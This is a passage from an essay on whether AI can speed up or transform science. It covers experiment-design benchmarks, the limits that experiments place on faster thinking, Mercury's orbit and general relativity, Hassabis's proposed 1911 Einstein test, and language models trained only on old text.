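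FutureHouse also reports that the team took two and a half months, including the laboratory work, to go from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper. Part of that time went into building the system, so a second project might go faster. Robin's own thinking took perhaps two of the roughly 1,800 hours in that period.

Nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps people with dry macular degeneration. The disease usually gets worse over years, so a trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug slows it down, however fast Robin works.

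### Testing language models on experimental design

Robin's result is a single case, and researchers can't say how good its choices were without knowing what other experiments would have shown. A simulated world solves this problem because its designers know the right answer. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ten such worlds, each based on a scientific model. One is about how dugongs (large sea mammals) grow, and a language model chooses the ages at which to measure them. A formula with some randomness generates each result.

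The test scores the choice of experiments separately from the conclusions. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), the language model can choose up to ten experiments, and the program compares the expected information gain of its choices with that of the best of 100 random experiments. If the best random experiment were worth 0.8 bits and the model chose one worth 0.3, it would fall short by 0.5 bits. The model also has to explain what it has learned to a second model that has not seen the data. The explanation scores well if it helps the second model make accurate predictions.

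In January 2025, all the approaches that Gandhi and colleagues tried did poorly on both tasks. The language models of that time were much weaker than today's, so we can infer little from these results about what current ones can do. The test's design will stay useful longer than the scores because it can catch a model that draws sensible conclusions from badly chosen data, which a test on a fixed dataset would miss.

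*Model Discovery Agent*, from August 2026, combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, the approach that grew out of Lindley's measure. It writes its hypotheses as small programs that assign probabilities to possible results, so a computer can calculate how much each experiment should reveal. One system it is compared with receives the same experimental data but makes predictions without building an explicit model, which helps separate the benefit of interpreting data well from that of choosing it well.

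It uses only seven of the ten worlds. In two of the others, a language model plays the human participants, so an agent that did well there would have learned about another model's preferences rather than how a natural process works.

All these worlds also have a hidden formula and a fixed set of measurements to choose from. ARC-AGI-3 leaves more for the player to discover, since its games come without instructions, but the possible actions are still given in advance. Bell wasn't choosing from a given set of options when she decided to record the scruff on faster paper.

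### When thinking is no longer the slow part

If a project needs T weeks of thinking and E weeks of experiments, and a machine thinks s times faster than people, the project takes

T/s + E

weeks. Suppose T is 60 and E is 40. Thinking 100 times faster reduces the total from 100 weeks to 40.6, or about 41. Thinking a million times faster still leaves 40. But if the machine also halves the time spent on experiments, the project takes 20.6 weeks, or about 21. Once thinking is fast, almost all further progress has to come from the experiments.

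Something similar happened in quantum physics in 2014. Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student in Vienna, and his colleagues had spent months at a blackboard trying to design an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that combined standard laboratory parts in new ways, and it found a design overnight. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, getting the experiment to work took four more years. Even if the team would have needed another year to find the design by hand, Melvin cut the remaining time only from five years to four.

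The physicists disagreed about what Melvin had contributed. The design was asymmetric although the state they wanted was symmetric, and Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, thought the group had missed the design because of some bias. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, credited Melvin's speed more than insight. He thought the group could have found the design without the program, though he admitted that they hadn't.

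Scientists can finish a set of experiments sooner by making each one quicker, running several at once, or doing fewer. Robots help with the first two, although they can't make yeast grow faster. Doing fewer requires choosing them well. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2021 project in which a program searched for the best conditions for an enzyme test. The program fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to pick the next conditions to try. It needed to test only 7 percent of the possible combinations. If testing all of them had taken 40 weeks, testing 7 percent would have taken less than three.

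However, that comparison is with testing everything, which no good scientist would do. The 2004 study did compare a program with people, but on a small problem with a known list of possible answers. Neither result shows that a machine can choose experiments better than the best scientists when the possible answers are unknown.

Someone who believes in a human-level ceiling could argue that faster thinking still leads to better choices, and it would if the choice only needed more calculation, such as comparing the expected information gain of a million possible experiments. A mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person could do nearly two years' worth of thinking in a week before deciding what to do next. The extra thinking wouldn't help if the mind never thought of the right hypothesis, because calculating for longer wouldn't add that hypothesis to its list.

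There is also a limit to how much choosing better tests can help. If each test gives a yes or a no, no method can guarantee identifying one of 64 equally likely enzymes in fewer than six tests, for the same reason that the lamp with 20 switches takes at least 20 looks. People may already be near that limit on well-defined problems like these, but nobody can calculate it for open-ended ones.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

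Dario Amodei discussed the same question in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or one more machine, and Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. He wrote that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that more pilots are little use once it has run out of planes. He listed several things that could similarly limit the value of more intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human institutions such as laws and clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

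The example with 40 weeks of experiments mainly illustrates the first of these. Cells and animals take time to grow, and an experiment often can't start until the previous one has finished. The biologist and computer scientist Jennifer Listgarten made a similar point about data when she told Quanta Magazine that the experiments behind AlphaFold's training data had cost about $20 billion, and that fields without such data will "need to get back to the bench and do more experiments".

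Amodei nevertheless expected AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, making it about ten times faster. At that rate, the 100-week project in the example would take ten weeks. Thinking would take 0.6 weeks, leaving 9.4 weeks for the experiments, less than a quarter of the original 40. His prediction therefore depends on AI changing how experiments are done. He thought the limits would be strict at first, but that intelligent systems would find ways around many of them, for instance by learning from cells in a dish what people now learn from animals.

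He also argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few new tools, such as gene sequencing and CRISPR, which let scientists measure or change things they previously couldn't. Inventing more of these tools would shorten thousands of later experiments. Choosing what data to collect would then include deciding what instrument to build, which neither Adam nor Robin did. Robin could propose RNA sequencing because people had already invented it.

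Krenn's programs come closer, since they design new arrangements of equipment. In 2025 he and two other physicists published computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Simulations suggest that some would be more sensitive than the best next-generation designs people had proposed. They would still have to be built, with kilometres of vacuum pipe. The LIGO detectors, which first recorded a gravitational wave in 2015, took decades to plan and build.

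## Mercury's orbit and the test of rediscovering relativity

Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. They had tried to explain it with an unseen planet, because irregularities in Uranus's orbit had led to the discovery of Neptune.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from where Newton's law of gravity put it, roughly a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. (An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.) The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated from the errors where this planet would have to be, and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place on 23 September 1846,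 the day he got the letter.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. Its orbit is an ellipse, and the point closest to the Sun, called the *perihelion*, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century. Le Verrier found another 38 that he couldn't explain, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. At that rate the extra movement would take three million years to complete a circle.

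Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then reported seeing a black spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier accepted it as the missing planet, soon known as Vulcan. By his own calculation, it was only about a seventeenth as massive as Mercury, too light to cause the whole shift. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed it because it doesn't exist.

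Others tried changing the law of gravity. Newton's force weakens with the square of the distance, and in 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the perihelion moves by about πδ radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so Hall's law gives

π × 0.00000016 × 415 ≈ 0.00021 radians,

or 43 arcseconds. But Hall had picked the exponent to get this answer. The Moon's orbit should have shifted too, and within ten years better calculations of its motion had ruled his law out.

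In 1859 Vulcan was a good hypothesis. It fitted everything known about gravity, it gave astronomers somewhere to look, and the last hypothesis of its kind had led to the discovery of Neptune. A person or machine that ranked explanations by how well similar ones had done before would have put it first.

### Forty-three arcseconds

In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest path available. Even a planet alone with its star doesn't quite return to where it started. On each orbit its perihelion advances by

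Δφ = 6πGM / [c² · a · (1 − e²)]

radians. Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how stretched the ellipse is. In metres and seconds, GM is 1.327 × 10^20, c² is 8.988 × 10^16 and a is 5.791 × 10^10. Mercury's e is 0.2056, so 1 − e² is 0.9577 and

Δφ = 6π × 1.327 × 10^20 / (8.988 × 10^16 × 5.791 × 10^10 × 0.9577) ≈ 5.02 × 10^-7 radians.

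There are 206,265 arcseconds in a radian, so over a century the shift is

5.02 × 10^-7 × 415 × 206,265 ≈ 43 arcseconds.

The same formula gives less than 4 arcseconds for the Earth, which is farther from the Sun and takes longer to go round it.

Unlike Hall, Einstein had no number to adjust. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a post by a theoretical physicist, calls the result a very good "postdiction", since astronomers already knew the answer. Einstein also predicted something new, that starlight passing the Sun should bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. British astronomers tested this during a 1919 eclipse and announced that he was right, and much better measurements have since confirmed it.

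### A man in free fall

Einstein sought a new theory of gravity because Newton's conflicted with his own special theory of relativity, not because of Mercury's orbit. Special relativity, published in 1905, implies that no signal can travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. In 1907, in the patent office in Bern, Einstein realized that "if a man falls freely, he would not feel his weight". Djajadikerta quotes this recollection in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay for the publisher Asimov Press.

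Conversely, someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as on Earth, and no experiment inside the lift would reveal the difference. Einstein assumed this *equivalence principle* and asked what followed from it. A beam of light crossing the accelerating lift would seem to curve towards the floor, so gravity should bend light too. He needed eight more years, and geometry he learned with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, to turn the principle into a complete theory.

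Einstein used Mercury mainly to check his theory. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift in Mercury's orbit from an early version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. He kept that version for two more years anyway. When his final equations gave the right number in November 1915, he was too excited to work for days.

### When an anomaly brings down a framework

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn discussed Mercury in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists usually work within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm. Every paradigm has anomalies, and scientists usually treat them as puzzles to solve within it. For sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the point where the Moon comes closest to the Earth. Then Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the calculation,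 not the theory. Rejecting Newton's theory because of the Moon or Uranus would have been a mistake.

On Kuhn's account, an anomaly is more likely to cause a crisis if it casts doubt on a basic assumption, gets in the way of something practical, or defeats the best people in the field for a long time. Even then, scientists don't give up a framework until they have another to replace it. The crisis that led to relativity came from the study of light and electricity, not from Mercury's orbit. Hardly anyone doubted Newton because of Mercury until Einstein offered an alternative.

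If Kuhn is right, noticing that something doesn't fit, as Bell did with her charts, is a different skill from knowing which anomaly deserves a new theory. The size of the discrepancy isn't a reliable guide, since Mercury's tiny error required a new theory and the enormous error in the Moon's motion did not.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis proposed testing whether a machine could do what Einstein did, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the translation printed in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system "only on knowledge available up to 1911" and see whether it could derive something like general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, a machine with all the cognitive abilities that people have.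 He had earlier asked whether a system that plays Go could also have invented the game.

The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. By the end of that year, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a first estimate of how much the Sun bends light, so a model trained on German physics journals would already have his most original idea. It would still have a lot to work out, since Einstein needed four more years to complete general relativity, but a 1904 cut-off would be a much better test of whether a machine can come up with the idea itself.

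Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal version in *The Einstein Test*. Developers would first submit the design of their system and its training procedure. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough and give the system a dataset with everything known up to that point and nothing later. Keeping the choice secret from the developers prevents them from building a system that is good only at rediscovering relativity.

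The examiners also have to avoid giving away the answer. Asking for a new theory of gravity is a hint, because Einstein chose that problem himself. Picking the best of a model's many attempts would be a bigger hint. If a model wrote a million theories and an examiner who knew relativity picked it out, the examiner would have supplied about 20 bits of the answer, by the measure Gowers suggested for proofs. The model should therefore have to choose one theory itself and calculate Mercury's shift from it without adjusting anything.

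### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have trained language models on nothing but old text. None had yet been shown to derive general relativity by late 2026. These are some of the main ones:

| Model | Text from before | Adjustable values | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1900 | 0.34 billion | 2.9 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion |
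| TypewriterLM | 1914 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion |
| talkie | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |

Mr. Chatterbox learned from 28,035 Victorian books, according to Willison. Talkie is the largest of these models, but it can't take Hassabis's test because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by its cut-off. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the imaginary machine in Turing's 1936 paper.

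The closest attempt so far is Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, which produced GPT-1900. Hla gave the model extra training on physics texts and then rewarded it for reasoning about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, these included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why the physics it knew failed. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But someone had already picked out the observations that mattered and told the model that they contradicted what it knew. The rewards could also have taught the model some modern physics if they depended on agreement with it.

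*GPT-1905* describes a sister model trained on text that covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work but not special relativity. This makes the model a fairer test of who could have had Einstein's ideas, though it is probably much too small to settle the question.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested several of these models on easy school science questions with about four possible answers each. TypewriterLM got 43 percent right and talkie got 56 percent, while guessing would get about 25 percent. A modern model with only four billion adjustable values got 77 percent. A model that does poorly on school science isn't going to find a new theory of gravity, though some of the questions may be unfair to a model from 1913.

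Talkie's best-known success is in computer programming, which didn't exist when its texts were written. Levine and his co-authors showed it a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct answers were either single lines or small changes to the examples. Modern models of the same design did far better.

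### Later knowledge gets in

Training a model on old text proves little if the text describes the discovery the model is supposed to make. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronisms, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some documents have the wrong date, and old books may come with a modern introduction or footnotes. Conventional software for turning scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from its output as from text copied by people. Newer software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

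GPT-1900 has a similar problem. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the training text for the standard model includes some data from after 1900, so Hla also trained a stricter version.

Training a model that only continues text to answer questions brings further risks. Talkie's developers used one modern Claude model to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a website. Luo's team had Claude write some of the questions, but allowed only answers made up of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

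To check for leaks, Luo's team measured how surprising several models found descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

P is the probability the model gives to the text, and a byte is roughly one letter. If a model gives a 100-letter description a probability of 2^−100, its surprise is one bit per byte. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on old text had higher surprise on descriptions of events after their cut-off, while a modern model's surprise hardly changed with the date of the event. This shows that the cut-offs mostly work, but a few sentences about curved space could still have got through, and those could be enough to spoil this test.

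A modern model wouldn't be as weak at physics, but its training data includes the answer. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in history. Models trained on old text were best at recognising which answer suited a period between 1831 and 1930, but commercial models were much better at writing one.

Another way to run the test is to hide the names from a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion adjustable values pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's, and asked which one reinterpreted the facts instead of adding something to the old theory. The model was right in 87 percent of trials with the names left in and 48 percent with them replaced, while guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers conclude that it behaved as if it were recalling the answers. However, it still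 picked Einstein in all 12 trials without names, perhaps because it recognised the formulas. Two of the five pairs were invented, so the model can't have read about them, but removing the names lowered its score on those too. Names may therefore help it understand what a formula is about as well as remember who was right.

Invented worlds avoid leaks because nobody has written about their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses them to test separate parts of a physicist's work, including finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, and predicting from it. Such worlds also allow a comparison with people, which the 1911 test doesn't because every living physicist already knows about relativity.

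### Built to predict

Alvin Djajadikerta, a neuroscientist by training, argues in his Asimov Press essay that current systems predict well within a framework but are not built to replace it. Developers usually train a system to make fewer errors on data that someone has already sorted into categories, so it learns to work within those categories. He fears "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while people get worse at asking new kinds of questions.

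One of Djajadikerta's examples is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in the 1840s and found that they were more common on low ground. Farr thought bad air collected there, but the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but couldn't have come up with the idea of germs, because nobody had recorded any.

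But no person could have discovered germs from Farr's records either. The London doctor John Snow made progress in 1854 by collecting different data. He took the addresses of people who had died and found out which company supplied water to each house. Farr's records lacked the right measurement, and a machine that could request new measurements would not have been limited to those records.

Djajadikerta's more convincing example is a network trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but it learned a patchwork of rules that happened to work rather than a representation of gravity. In this case the data were sufficient, and Newton did find a single law behind such paths.

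His strongest point is about how to judge new ideas. A system that generates theories needs a way to decide which to keep. The easiest is to check whether they agree with accepted science, but a new framework would do badly on that check. Checking theories against the data would not have been enough in 1905 either, because Lorentz's theory explained the known experiments about as well as Einstein's. Lorentz kept the ether, the invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, and proposed that objects shrink as they move through it. Einstein's theory, which did without the ether, proved much more fruitful.

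Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, thinks language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations when data are scarce, as he argues in *LLMs can't jump*. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports his argument that a system driven by prediction errors would have had no reason to reject Newton's theory, whose only known failure was Mercury's orbit. It would have invented the planet Vulcan to explain the orbit, as astronomers did. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it couldn't reach those assumptions, because Einstein got them by imagining what falling feels like, and a language model has no body.

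The best reply is that a system's training doesn't determine everything it can do afterwards. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, yet some of them developed theories of gravity. A model trained to predict human writing also has to learn how people argue, including those who attacked the accepted view. An idea doesn't have to come from a feeling to be useful, either. Einstein's thought that a falling man wouldn't feel his own weight fits in one sentence, and a model that wrote it down could work out the consequences without ever having fallen.

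Developers can reward simplicity as well as accuracy. One method adds the length of a theory to the length of the corrections needed to make it fit the data, then chooses the theory with the smallest total. On Mercury alone, this would probably favour Hall, who changed one number in Newton's law. With the Moon and the bending of light included, Hall's law would need more and more corrections, while Einstein's theory would not. The method might then pick Einstein's theory from a list of candidates, but a machine would still have to come up with the theory first.

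Nobody has shown a machine doing that. In early 2026 a model from OpenAI proposed a formula about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei, and an internal model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicist Andrew Strominger had chosen the problem because he could state it clearly, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12. One of the researchers, John Sous, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. But he thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, and he says it isn't yet clear whether AI can run research from start to finish.

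These results support Djajadikerta's description of what current systems do well. They support his explanation less strongly, because people rarely replace frameworks either. For example, some physicists kept the ether even though they had bodies and had not been trained to minimise prediction error.

### What a pass or a failure would show

Almost nobody would have passed Hassabis's test. Henri Poincaré, perhaps the leading mathematician of the time, had much of the mathematics of special relativity but wouldn't give up the ether. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity in 1913, but it predicted that Mercury's perihelion would shift in the opposite direction from the one observed. David Hilbert was close to the final equations in 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer.

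We would therefore learn very little if a machine failed the test. It could still be a better physicist than nearly everyone alive in 1911. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that Elon Musk objected to the test for this reason, saying it defines superintelligence rather than AGI. Hassabis could answer that AGI should have every ability that any human has shown, including Einstein's.

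Today's old-text models might fail the test because they are weak in general, not because they lack creativity. TypewriterLM's training text would take a person about 300 years to read without a break, far more than Einstein read, yet the model still does poorly at school science. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Unless researchers find a way for models to learn much more from each page, there may not be enough old writing to train one as strong as today's best.

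A clean pass would be far more informative. It would show that a machine can form a hypothesis that changes the framework with little help from the data, and Zahavy would have to give up his claim. But it wouldn't refute a human-level ceiling, because someone who believes in one could say that the machine had only matched Einstein, though faster. That reply would be harder to defend if the same machine passed on most of the other breakthroughs a committee could choose, because no scientist has had so many ideas of that kind in so many fields.

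*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also considers the possibility that machines will rediscover old theories and find the laws of invented worlds but make no comparable advance in real physics. That would suggest that the remaining theories are too complicated or too hard to test, and that the machines' limitations are not the only obstacle.

Quantum gravity, the attempt to combine general relativity with quantum theory, may be such a case. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal he had developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. The proposal recovers Einstein's equations at low energies, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity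 stunt". Even if the mathematics is sound, physicists have no measurement like Mercury's 43 arcseconds to help them choose between this proposal and the several candidate theories they already have.
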